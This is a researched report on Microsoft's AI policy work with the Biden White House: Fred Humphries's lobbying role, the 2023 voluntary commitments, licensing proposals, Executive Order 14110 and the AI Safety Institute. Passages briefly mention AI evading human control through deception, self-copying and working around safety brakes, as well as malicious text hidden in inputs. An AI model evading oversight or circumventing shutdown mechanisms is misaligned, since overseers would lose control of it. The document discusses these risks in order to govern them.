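# Fred Humphries and Microsoft's Work with the Biden White House on AI

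## Who Fred Humphries is and who spoke for Microsoft on AI

Fred Humphries is Microsoft's corporate vice president for US government affairs. He leads the US Government Affairs (USGA) office, which represents the company to federal, state and local government and lobbies on its behalf. He held the post throughout Joe Biden's presidency, from January 2021 to January 2025. In the second half of that term, the White House tried to shape how companies build and release the most capable AI systems, largely through voluntary promises and an executive order. Microsoft was one of those companies and had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

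Microsoft promised the administration that it would test its AI systems, protect them and report on them. Whether the company kept those promises is a separate question from what Humphries had to do with them. His role is harder to determine than his job title suggests, because other people at Microsoft did most of the public talking about AI.

### A career in government affairs

Humphries rose through Democratic politics. National Journal's *CVP, U.S. Government Affairs, Microsoft*, a profile with an interview, traces his career from a Tennessee state agency and the governor's office to Washington, where he became chief of staff to Representative Sanford Bishop in 1993. He later held two jobs at the Democratic National Committee, the second as political director in 2000. Between those jobs, he worked in congressional affairs at the American Medical Association, advised Richard Gephardt,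 then leader of the House Democrats, for two years, and ran public policy at the telephone company Qwest for a year.

Humphries joined Microsoft in 2000 to build a team that dealt with governors, mayors and other state and local officials. He became managing director of USGA in 2009 and corporate vice president in 2015, according to *Fred Humphries*, a profile by Meridian, a Washington non-profit on whose board he sits. The profile describes him as Microsoft's chief public policy advocate on federal, state and civic affairs, and credits him with setting the company's strategy toward government on AI and other issues. He also oversees the team that deals with the United Nations and chairs an internal council that reviews Microsoft's government work worldwide.

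CNAS's *Frederick S. Humphries, Jr*, another version of the official biography, has a similar list that includes "emerging technologies" but doesn't mention AI. Neither profile is dated, so we can't tell from them when AI was added to his job description. An official biography is also evidence of what someone is responsible for, which may differ from what they did.

Humphries described his job more concretely in a video for students, FIU's *Fred Humphries, Corporate VP of US Government Affairs, Microsoft*, apparently recorded in 2019. He calls himself the company's "ambassador to the White House", the rest of the executive branch, Congress and the states. His task that morning was to check on a licence application to do business with the Chinese company Huawei. The next day he might work on international cybersecurity norms or a privacy measure on the California ballot. He doesn't mention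 AI in the video. Work like this mostly happens in meetings and phone calls, and leaves little for outsiders to read.

### The administration's AI work, 2023 to 2025

The events that matter here fall within about two years.

- **January 2023.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency within the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and managing the risks of AI systems.
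- **May 2023.** Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met technology executives at the White House, among them Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Biden stressed that companies must make sure their products are safe before deploying them, as The Washington Times (2023) reported.
- **July 21, 2023.** Seven companies, Microsoft among them, made the White House commitments, eight voluntary promises on AI safety, security and trust. Some concern red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Another concerns the protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights has the model.
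- **October 30, 2023.** Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies, NIST included, a long list of tasks on AI. The Commerce Department then set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST to test advanced models.
- **January 2025.** Biden left office and President Donald Trump revoked the order. The institute continued under Trump as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Brad Smith and the responsible AI staff

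Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and vice chair, spoke for the company at nearly every step. Days after Nadella's visit to the White House, Smith said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that "inevitably we will need new laws and new regulations". Later that month he argued for regulating advanced models under rules like those banks follow against fraud and terrorism, according to Jeremy Kahn's Fortune article *Microsoft: Advanced A.I. models need government regulation* (2023). In September he made the same case to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in written testimony on AI legislation (Smith, 2023).

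Smith also signed Microsoft's statement on the White House commitments, *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*, in which he thanked six colleagues by name. One was Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, who sponsors the company's responsible AI programme jointly with Smith. The others were Natasha Crampton, Sarah Bird, Eric Horvitz, Hanna Wallach and Ece Kamar, whom he credited with leading roles in that work. Humphries's absence from the list means little, because Smith was thanking people who set the company's rules for AI, do the research or build the systems, and he named no lobbyists.

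Microsoft's technical side also worked on policy. By February 2024, the Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's internal rules for AI, had its own senior director of public policy, Amanda Craig, who answered questions under that title in Canada's Parliament (Craig, 2024). *Senior Director, Government Affairs*, a 2026 Microsoft job posting copied on a job board, suggests how the technical and lobbying sides fit together. It sought a "lead U.S. federal AI policy strategist" to work out the company's positions closely with the Office of Responsible AI, the research division and the product teams, and then to argue for them in Washington. If Microsoft also worked that way in 2023, the substance of its promises would have come largely from Crampton's and Scott's side of the company, while USGA presented them to officials and reported back what officials wanted. That seems plausible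 only up to a point, because the posting postdates the Biden administration by at least a year and the arrangement may have been new.

 Put more plainly, that division of labour is a guess about 2023, drawn from a document of 2026.

Microsoft's policy blog also suggests that Smith, rather than Humphries, spoke for the company on AI. Humphries's author page lists eight posts, from July 2015 to June 2021. They cover education bills, a reform of the law on electronic privacy, two museum openings, the 2016 party conventions, racial equity and a transatlantic technology alliance, and no title mentions AI. Smith's page had a new post on AI and jobs as late as June 10, 2026. Microsoft doesn't seem to have barred government affairs staff from the blog, since its list of posts for 2024 includes one by a lawyer in state government affairs on that year's session of the Washington state legislature.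 But Humphries's page lists no posts on any subject after June 2021, so the lack of later posts on AI is weak evidence about his role on AI in particular.

### The statement of June 2025

Humphries's clearest public statement on AI policy appeared in a corrected Guardian article five months after Biden left office. The Guardian had first reported remarks by Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, under a headline saying that Trump's plan to stop states regulating AI would "hold us back". Horvitz had in fact said that regulation, done properly, can speed the field up. The first version noted that Microsoft declined to comment. The version of June 24, 2025, *Regulation ‘done properly’ can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist*, replaced that note with a comment from Humphries. News Sniffer, which archives changes to news stories, holds both versions.

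Humphries said the country must avoid a future in which "50 different states have enacted 50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". Microsoft therefore supported federal preemption on the safety and security of frontier models, the most capable AI models. A national law would override state laws on that subject, but states could still act in areas where they have "traditionally exercised authority".

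The proposal before Congress that month went much further and would have barred states for ten years from making "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Guardian noted a Financial Times report that Microsoft was lobbying for the ban alongside Google, Meta and Amazon. Humphries's quoted words neither endorse nor reject the ban. Taken literally, his position is narrower, but a company could hold it and still back the ban as the closest available option, so his statement doesn't rebut the report. The statement does show that Humphries could speak for Microsoft on frontier safety, but it is poor evidence of what he was telling the Biden White House two years earlier.

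### What the office told state legislators

*The AI Moment*, a USGA slide deck, is closer to the period. In it, Ryan Harkins, a senior director of public policy at USGA, addressed state legislators. The deck has no date, but one of its charts runs to 2023 and it discusses GPT-4, the OpenAI model released that year. Much of it is a primer on how language models work, in which Harkins writes that "what these models do is Math" and describes a model guessing the missing word in a sentence about "a beautiful blue" something.

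The policy part begins with a "five-point blueprint" for governing AI. The first three points are that governments should build on official AI safety frameworks, require "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure, and fit the law to the different layers of AI technology. The other two are transparency, with access for academics, and partnerships between government and business. In his Senate testimony, Smith also asked for safety brakes and for law that reflects the technology's architecture. So the office was presenting the same AI programme as Smith, and the people Harkins quoted were Nadella and Smith.

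Harkins then suggested that states pass comprehensive privacy laws, review existing laws for gaps, require risk assessments for automated systems that make consequential decisions, and act against political deepfakes. They could also write NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into their rules for government purchasing. None of these is a state safety rule for frontier models. The list is therefore consistent with what Humphries said in 2025, and the office may well have drawn the same line between federal and state responsibilities before Trump returned to power.

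### The lobbying filings

Microsoft's quarterly reports on its federal lobbying, required by the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, are the only kind of record that ties Humphries by name to lobbying in the Biden years. The reports sort the work into broad issue areas and list the subjects raised, the government bodies contacted and the people who acted as lobbyists in each area.

The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2023) for Microsoft, signed on April 20 and covering January to March, lists AI as one of 29 subjects under the computer industry heading. Microsoft named 14 lobbyists for that area, including Humphries. It reported contacts with both houses of Congress and 25 departments, agencies and offices, among them the Executive Office of the President, the White House science office and the Commerce Department. The report lists NIST by name only under the science heading, though a contact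 with NIST could also count as one with Commerce, its parent department.

By the autumn of 2024 the AI entries had become much more specific. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2024), signed on October 21, lists "Authorization and Funding for the US AI Safety Institute" as a subject. It also lists the CREATE AI Act, which would set up shared computing and data for AI researchers, and bills on a national AI commission, AI risk management and AI in political advertising. Microsoft did not list the executive order by name. Humphries was one of 11 lobbyists for the area.

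| Filing signed | Entries on AI under the computer industry heading | Lobbyists named there |
|---|---|---|
| April 20, 2023 | AI in general, including facial recognition; Algorithmic Accountability Act | 14, with Humphries |
| October 21, 2024 | AI in general; AI Safety Institute funding; CREATE AI Act and other AI bills | 11, with Humphries |

These entries are limited evidence of what Humphries did on AI. Microsoft named him in all 13 issue areas of both filings, including high-speed rail in the Pacific Northwest, as one would expect for the head of the office. A specialist such as Tom Roesser appears only under tax. Both filings also list the same 25 government bodies, and the form doesn't link a contact to a subject or a person. The filings do show that Humphries lobbied in the area that included AI, and that his office brought up the AI Safety Institute's funding with someone in government.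 Whom he met, what he asked for and whether he had any part in the White House commitments remain unknown. One filing comes before the months when the administration drew up the commitments and the order, and the other comes after.

Spending figures don't help much either. Legis1, a service that summarises lobbying records, put Microsoft's in-house lobbying at $2.25 million or more for the last quarter of 2024, but that sum covers every subject from taxes to climate. Microsoft was not alone in its interest in AI. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that 15 of the 20 biggest spenders on lobbying had lobbied on AI, and its *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* partly attributes the surge in AI lobbying to the executive order.

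Microsoft's filing for the quarter in which Humphries made his preemption statement doesn't show whether the company lobbied on the ban on state AI laws. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2025), signed on July 21, still lists funding for the AI Safety Institute. It names the budget bill that contained the ban, but only for the bill's tax provisions. Any lobbying on the ban would have to fall under the general entry for AI.

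A year later, the AI Safety Institute entry was gone. Smith was still the company's public voice on AI policy, and told Fortune (2026) that "the government doesn't have the tools it needs". Humphries was still lobbying for Microsoft, which named him again in its *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on July 20, 2026. The form gives no job titles, but his author page and the Meridian profile both still describe him as head of US government affairs.

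## What Microsoft promised in July 2023

The seven companies spent about ten weeks working out the White House commitments with the administration, according to Shivaram's NPR report, *Biden and tech leaders announce commitments to manage artificial intelligence*. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) attributes them to "months of behind-the-scenes lobbying" but names no lobbyists. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reports that Brad Smith represented Microsoft at the White House on July 21. Microsoft's own list of fourteen commitments is dated two days earlier and names no author.

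### The eight White House commitments

The official text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In it, the companies agreed to:

1. red-team their models or systems, with their own staff and outside experts, for risks such as help with weapons, hacking, self-copying and discrimination
2. share information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards
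3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders, partly by limiting access to staff who need it
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses
5. develop watermarks or other ways of marking AI-generated audio and images (the promise leaves out text)
6. publish reports on significant new models, covering their abilities, limits and safety tests
7. give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy
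8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education about AI.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. An outsider can see whether a company published a report on a new model, but almost any research programme would satisfy the seventh promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticises the wording as often vague, with no criteria for deciding when a company has done enough. The companies said they intended the promises to last until regulation covered "substantially the same issues".

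### Microsoft's fourteen commitments

Microsoft (2023) went further than the White House text in several places. Eleven of its fourteen commitments concern Microsoft's own actions, though some of those depended on other companies or agencies. The other three are promises to support public policy.

| No. | What Microsoft promised | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red-team AI systems, with independent testers for high-risk ones | Conduct |
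| 2 | Join other developers in a forum on standards for safety testing | Conduct |
| 3 | Mark AI-generated images with their origin | Conduct |
| 4 | Implement NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and attest to this to customers | Conduct |
| 5 | Build safety into high-risk models and applications | Conduct |
| 6 | Find and reduce cybersecurity risks in its AI products | Conduct |
| 7 | Take part in an exchange of information on threats to highly capable models | Conduct |
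| 8 | Support a licensing regime for highly capable models | Policy |
| 9 | Support know-your-customer rules for AI services | Policy |
| 10 | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and document its abilities and limits | Conduct |
| 11 | Give academic researchers more access to models | Conduct |
| 12 | Explore joining a pilot of a national AI research resource | Conduct |
| 13 | Publish an annual transparency report | Conduct |
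| 14 | Support a national registry of high-risk AI systems | Policy |

Microsoft had already made many of these promises in *Governing AI* (2023), a May 25 white paper with a foreword by Smith. The paper included the independent testers, the NIST framework, the transparency report, the licensing regime and the registry. Microsoft wrote it partly in response to the White House's call for commitments that month. The July list is therefore weak evidence that ten weeks of talks changed the company's position much, although White House pressure may have shaped the May paper too.

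### Promises about its own conduct

Microsoft promised two kinds of independent red teaming. Before releasing a new, highly capable model it had trained itself, it would have at least one outside expert test the model, including for dangerous capabilities. For a high-risk application, the testers only had to be independent of the team building the product, so they could be Microsoft employees. Microsoft borrowed this arrangement from the financial services industry. It promised to share summaries of the results with "key stakeholders", a group it didn't define, and to include summarised results in the documentation for models it trained.

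Microsoft promised to write a safety plan for each highly capable model before training began, listing the measures that would keep the process safe. It did not promise to publish the plan or show it to a regulator, so this is one of the harder promises for an outsider to check.

"Safety brakes" would apply to systems Microsoft built that used a highly capable model to control critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. These systems had to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or shut down if they behaved in unintended ways. In the May paper, Microsoft compared this to the brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in 1854 by cutting his elevator's cable. It also addressed the objection that a very capable AI might work around its brakes. It replied that testers from the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, had found GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude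 not capable enough to evade human oversight. That is a fair point about the models of early 2023 but is weak evidence about later ones, and Microsoft accepted that testing had to continue.

Microsoft said it would encrypt model weights in storage and in transit, "where applicable", and would monitor its systems for theft by insiders and outsiders. The annual transparency report would describe how the company governed AI and give case studies. The sixth White House commitment called for reports on particular models, which Microsoft dealt with separately in the documentation for each product.

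Few of the promises had deadlines. Microsoft expected to finish its system for marking images from Bing Image Creator and Microsoft Designer by the end of 2023. Together with Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI, it also promised to update the White House at the end of the year on their progress on standards for evaluating safety risks. Microsoft said it would state in customer contracts that its work was aligned with NIST's framework, and it asked for an executive order requiring similar statements from some federal suppliers.

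### Promises to support public policy

Microsoft could keep its three policy promises by arguing for a law, even if Congress never passed one. Paul Barrett of New York University raised a related worry in Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023), published eleven days before the White House event. He expected companies enthusiastic about regulation in general to find fault with every specific bill, as they had with bills on social media.

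The know-your-customer proposal came from banking, where firms must verify who their customers are, judge the risk they pose and watch for suspicious transactions. Microsoft proposed a version for AI that it called KY3C, for cloud, customers and content. Developers of powerful models would have to know the cloud data centers where their models were built and run. The company that dealt directly with a customer would have to know who that customer was, at least for sensitive uses. Content that AI had made or altered would be labeled so that the public could recognize it. Microsoft left open who should collect and keep the customer data.

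The registry would be a public website run by the federal government. Anyone could look up a high-risk AI system there and read, in non-technical language, how an organisation was using it and what it had done to make it safe. Microsoft modelled the registry on the one Amsterdam keeps of its own algorithms. The company offered to help design the template for entries and to share it with customers.

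### How the licensing regime would work

The licensing regime was the most ambitious of the three proposals, and it needed a new regulator to run it. Put together, the July list and the May paper describe these steps:

1. **Set a threshold.** The regulator would decide which models needed a licence, judging either by what a model can do or by the computing power used to train it. Microsoft thought that capability would last longer as a test but was harder to define. In May it had suggested starting with computing power and moving to capability "in short order".
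2. **Give notice.** A developer above the threshold would tell the regulator before starting a large training run, and would assess the model for dangerous or unexpected new abilities.
3. **Test before release.** Experts inside and outside the company would test the model at several checkpoints.
4. **Control the release.** How widely a developer could deploy the model would depend on the risks found and on how well users and regulators could manage what remained. Monitoring would continue after release.
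5. **License the data centers.** Operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety, and possibly for compliance with export controls. They might also report any customer whose use of computing power looked like a large training run.

The last step was how Microsoft expected to enforce the others. A developer that ignored the rules would still need a great many chips, and the data center operator could see who was using them.

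Microsoft was such an operator. It had built the Iowa supercomputer on which OpenAI developed GPT-4, which had more than 10,000 graphics processors when it was announced in 2020. Licensing would have put new duties on Microsoft's cloud business, but it might also have brought in customers if smaller operators struggled to qualify. Microsoft tried to address this concern in the May paper by saying that a licensed operator need not be a giant cloud company and that developers could qualify with their own data centers. Smaller operators would then be legally able to enter the market, but some might not be able to afford to comply.

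Other companies were unconvinced. IBM told the White House science office that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle", and both IBM and Google preferred to rely on existing agencies, Axios reported. Stability AI, a developer of open-source models, was wary of requirements that only a handful of firms could meet. Even Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who wanted a licensing regime, said that a burdensome one "would defeat the purpose" by shutting out all but the largest companies.

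*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that malicious developers would ignore a licensing requirement. It also argues that monitoring data centers to enforce one would work only for a while, because the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. It estimates that Falcon, one of the most capable open-source language models of the time, cost less than $1 million to train. On this view, a licensing threshold would work for a few years at most and would concentrate power in the companies that hold licences.

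Microsoft had partly conceded this when it said that a threshold based on computing power would not last. A threshold based on capability would be more accurate but harder for data center operators to enforce, because they can count chips more easily than they can judge what a customer's model will be able to do. The case for licensing is therefore stronger as a way to regulate the few most expensive models, the ones Microsoft had in mind, than as a lasting way to contain a given level of ability.

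Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) also calls licensing impractical and anti-competitive, but keeps two of its parts, common standards and a dedicated regulator. Smith continued to support licensing in his September 2023 testimony, where he backed a framework from Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal that would put it under an independent oversight body.

### Two limits in the wording

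The White House commitments that mention particular models cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House listed GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of existing models, so these commitments did not apply to any model then on the market. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that a company could release a new system as capable as GPT-4 without the commitments applying to it.

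Wang and colleagues point out that when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the wording to cover any new model stronger than the same company's previous best. This could matter for Microsoft, because the September wording would cover a model that was stronger than anything it had trained before but weaker than GPT-4, while the July wording would not. It isn't clear that the new wording bound the first seven companies, including Microsoft.

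The other limit is in Microsoft's own list and concerns OpenAI's models, which Microsoft sold access to through its cloud service, Azure. For those models, Microsoft promised to refer customers to the red-teaming results "that OpenAI makes available" and to use OpenAI's system cards, which describe a model and its risks.

Suppose two new models appeared, both more powerful than anything released by July 2023. OpenAI trained one, which Microsoft sold through Azure, and Microsoft trained the other.

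| | OpenAI's model on Azure | Microsoft's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan before training | Microsoft owed none | Microsoft had to write one |
| Outside red teaming | OpenAI owed it to the White House | Microsoft had to arrange it before release |
| Test results | Microsoft pointed customers to what OpenAI released | Microsoft had to share summaries |
| Documentation | Microsoft relied on OpenAI's system card | Microsoft had to write its own |

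This division made sense because OpenAI had trained the model, knew it best, and had made the same eight promises to the White House. Microsoft also had to have people outside the product team red-team any high-risk application it built on the model. But Azure customers depended on OpenAI for information about the model itself, so if OpenAI chose to publish very little, Microsoft could keep its promise while telling them very little.

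Microsoft's strictest promises on testing applied to models that it "may train itself in the future". This mattered in 2023 because much of what the company was selling ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

### Smith's case for the commitments and the first reactions

In the post that Microsoft published on July 21, Smith presented the commitments as a beginning. He wrote that they "create a foundation" for keeping the promise of AI ahead of its risks, and called them "a natural complement" to measures developed for high-risk uses in Europe and elsewhere. The European Union was then negotiating a binding AI law, which would carry penalties that the voluntary commitments lacked. According to Bloomberg Government, European leaders had accepted that they would need voluntary commitments until their law was in place. Smith's comparison is therefore reasonable if the commitments are seen as a stopgap, but misleading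 if readers take it to mean that they were as strong as a binding law. Smith himself had been calling for new laws since May.

Critics immediately questioned how the commitments would be enforced. O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported for the Associated Press that day, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, that the companies had agreed to some outside oversight, but the commitments didn't specify who would audit them or hold them to account. James Steyer, head of the non-profit Common Sense Media, told them that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. Bloomberg Government noted that no outside body had to approve a model before its release, and that companies had to report risks such as bias but not eliminate them.

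Others added criticisms over the following days. Fist wanted a way for companies to prove that they had kept a promise, especially on security, where a company can do something on paper without doing it well. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, Morar and Trivedi (2023) asked for target dates, independent audits and a bigger role for civil society, which the companies had agreed to consult only "as appropriate". In AI Now Institute's *Top tech firms commit to AI safeguards*, Amba Kak, who runs the research group, called the list "comfortable to business as usual" and noted that it did not deal with competition, a sensitive subject for a company of Microsoft's size.

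The administration didn't dispute that the commitments lacked enforcement. Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, called them "real" and "concrete" but said managing the risks would take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". He promised to take executive action in the coming weeks and to work with both parties on legislation. An official had told reporters the day before that the executive action would involve "more of a government role", according to The Washington Times (2023). The companies' promises would stay in force until new rules arrived, with nobody assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

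## The executive order, NIST and the AI Safety Institute

When Biden promised executive action in July 2023, Microsoft had already proposed five steps he could take by executive order. It included them in the document that listed its fourteen commitments. All five would spread NIST's AI Risk Management Framework across the federal government, mostly through purchasing.

Microsoft's first proposal was the most demanding. Agencies would buy AI for "critical decision systems", a term Microsoft didn't define, only from suppliers who attested that they met a minimum standard for following the framework. The government already used self-attestation for cybersecurity, and Microsoft proposed no outside check on suppliers' claims. The rule would have required little new work from Microsoft, since it had helped develop the framework, described its internal AI rules as closely aligned with it, and had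 just promised to attest to this in customer contracts.

### The five requests and the text of the order

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) reflected some of the requests more than others. It assigned much of the work to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage.

| Microsoft's request | Closest provision in the order | Match |
|---|---|---|
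| Suppliers attest that they follow the framework | OMB recommends how agencies should apply risk practices to the AI they buy and have vendors' claims evaluated | Weak |
| NIST opens a program office for the framework | NIST writes guidelines and tools to help agencies follow OMB's risk practices | Partial: similar work, no office |
| OMB and the government's purchasing agency write voluntary contract language | OMB develops a way to bring AI contracts into line with its guidance | Close |
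| Buyers get training on AI | Every agency offers AI training, including to procurement staff | Close, but broader |
| Agencies must adopt the framework | Agencies follow minimum practices, partly drawn from the framework, where AI affects people's rights or safety | Partial |

The order's section on government use of AI contains no attestation rule. OMB was to make recommendations to agencies on "independent evaluation of vendors' claims", which would be a tougher check than a supplier's own word, but only a recommended one. The drafters did suggest attestation elsewhere in the order, as a way for makers of synthetic DNA to show that they follow a screening framework.

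The minimum practices for agencies applied only to uses of AI that affected rights or safety. They included checking data quality, looking for discrimination, monitoring systems in use and giving people human review of adverse decisions. On critical infrastructure, the order went beyond Microsoft's five requests. It required the Department of Homeland Security to work the framework into safety guidelines for operators, and officials then had to take steps toward making at least parts of those guidelines mandatory.

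The order therefore left agencies free to ignore much of the framework. Three days later, Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced a bill to change that. Humphries endorsed the bill in a press release from the Office of Senator Jerry Moran, *Sens. Moran, Warner Introduce Legislation to Establish AI Guidelines for Federal Government* (2023). He said that government use of a widely recognized framework "can harness the power of AI and advance this technology safely", and that Microsoft looked forward to working with the senators.

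Humphries didn't mention the executive order, but another supporter, Michael Clauser of the software company Okta, did. Clauser described the bill as the next step because it would give the government legal authority to bind vendors as well as agencies. By his description, the bill covered the core of Microsoft's first and fifth requests. Humphries's two sentences are part of a long list of endorsements and are bland even for an endorsement, but they show him speaking on AI during the Biden years, in support of something Microsoft had asked for in July. They were addressed to Congress, so they don't show what he told the White House.

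### Reports on the largest models

The order's most forceful provisions relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Within 90 days, the Commerce Department had to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that posed serious risks. Models met this definition even if their developers added safeguards. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control by deception.

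Developers had to tell the government about:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack
- who held the model weights, and how they protected those
- the results of red teaming, and what they had done about the problems it found.

Because it is hard to know in advance what a model will be able to do, the order set a temporary threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second within one data center.

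The cluster rule covered machines that could train a reportable model in a matter of weeks. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the model reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall well short of that maximum, and at a third of it the same run would take about five weeks.

Parts of the order resemble the licensing regime that Microsoft had proposed. Microsoft had named computing power as one possible basis for a threshold, and had suggested requiring developers to give notice of large training runs and using data centers to help enforce the rules. But the order's reporting duty gave officials no power to refuse permission, so it did not stop a company from releasing a model it had reported as dangerous. Data centers did not need a license either.

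### The rule for cloud providers

A separate provision required Commerce to propose regulations that would make American cloud companies, of which Microsoft is one of the largest, report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information or lose the right to resell. The resellers would also have to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records of names, payment details and internet addresses.

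This resembles Microsoft's know-your-customer proposal, which also suggested that operators report computing use that looked like a large training run. Microsoft's version was broader in that it would have covered sensitive uses by customers of any nationality, but it was vaguer about who should collect the data.

### Whether Microsoft influenced the order

Microsoft had access to the administration. It had worked out the White House commitments with the administration shortly before the order, and its lobbyists had reported contacts with the Executive Office of the President earlier that year. Its proposals also came three months before Biden signed the order. Microsoft may have influenced the order, but its access and timing don't show that any provision came from the company, and Smith did not claim credit for any of them in his public response.

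The resemblances also have other explanations. In a reaction collected by the White House (2023), Representative Ted Lieu said that he and two colleagues had written to OMB in July to ask that the administration use the NIST framework "across agencies and vendors", which is close to what Microsoft requested that same month. The cloud rule builds on an order of January 19, 2021, the day before Trump's first term ended, that already dealt with foreign hackers' use of American cloud services, so the drafters could have taken the idea from that order rather than from Microsoft.

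### Microsoft's response

Smith welcomed the order on the day Biden signed it. In a post that the White House republished, he called it "another critical step forward in the governance of AI technology" and said it built on the July commitments. He also said AI had the potential to lower the government's costs and improve its services, a view that fits Microsoft's interests as a large federal supplier. He didn't mention the reporting duty or the cloud rule, the two parts most likely to impose new obligations on Microsoft. Kent Walker of Alphabet was a little more guarded, saying his company was still reviewing the text.

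Microsoft gave its views in more detail in a submission to NIST dated February 2, 2024, which Natasha Crampton signed as chief responsible AI officer. NIST had asked for advice on its tasks under the order. Microsoft (2024) replied that the science of testing AI was not yet ready for policymakers to rely on it as much as they wanted to. It said that researchers had no widely accepted way to prove that a test measured what it was supposed to measure, and that test questions leaked into training data, so a model could score well by having seen the answers. It also described checks for unexpected new abilities as "currently anecdotal".

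Microsoft illustrated the problem with two systems, one that summarizes sales tables and one that summarizes e-mails. An attacker could hide malicious text in the input of either, but no single test input would make sense to both. A standard set of questions would therefore mostly produce error messages from one of them. Microsoft wanted NIST to define the terms, set criteria for a good test and keep a catalogue of tests that federal agencies could rely on.

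The submission was also cautious about red teaming, the first item on both lists of July commitments. Microsoft wrote that it should not be "a panacea or … a universal requirement". Red teaming finds new kinds of failure at one moment in time but doesn't measure how often they happen. It was also expensive, at $25,000 to $75,000 for a typical exercise led by outside experts. Red-team results were the main safety evidence that the order required developers to report, so officials would learn which failures the testers had found but fairly little about how common they were.

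Microsoft said that companies could not test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks alone. People who understand these weapons and hold security clearances rarely know how to attack an AI system, so Microsoft asked for close cooperation and for agencies to take the lead on particular risks. It also warned that some tests might break existing laws, such as those on malware, and raised the question of legal protection for testers. These points are reasonable, though a company that expects to be tested has an interest in saying that the tests aren't good enough yet. In Microsoft's favour, it made specific proposals for improving them.

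### Joining the consortium and opening models to testing

Microsoft told NIST that it was keen to support this work through the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST launched that month with more than 200 members. Companies, universities and advocacy groups used the consortium to advise on guidelines and share methods. Wang and colleagues found that all sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments by the end of 2024 belonged to it.

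To test a company's models, the institute needed an agreement with the developer separate from consortium membership, and by the end of 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed one. Those agreements, which MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates to August 2024, let the institute's staff work directly with the companies' models to assess their risks. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies passed non-public information to the government through the consortium, so they did not count membership as sharing information with government, and Microsoft lost a point in their scoring as a result.

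Microsoft may have lacked an agreement for a fairly innocent reason, since much of what it sold ran on OpenAI's models, which the institute could examine under OpenAI's agreement. Google and Meta, which trained their own leading models, had no agreement either. But Microsoft had argued in February that testing for the gravest risks required working closely with government, and it ended the year without a formal agreement for the institute to test Microsoft's own models.

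### The attempt to put the institute into law

No law specifically authorized the institute, so a new administration could close or reshape it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* describes a bill to fix this, the Future of AI Innovation Act, led by Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Todd Young. A House committee approved a similar bill.

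Microsoft openly backed the effort. It signed a joint letter to the committees' leaders in July 2024 and another to the leaders of both parties in Congress on October 21, the same day as the lobbying filing that lists the institute's authorization and funding. In the October letter, ITI and ARI (2024), an industry association and an advocacy group, asked Congress to pass a final bill before the end of the year. They wanted an institute that would do research and test AI systems before release. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, signed separately.

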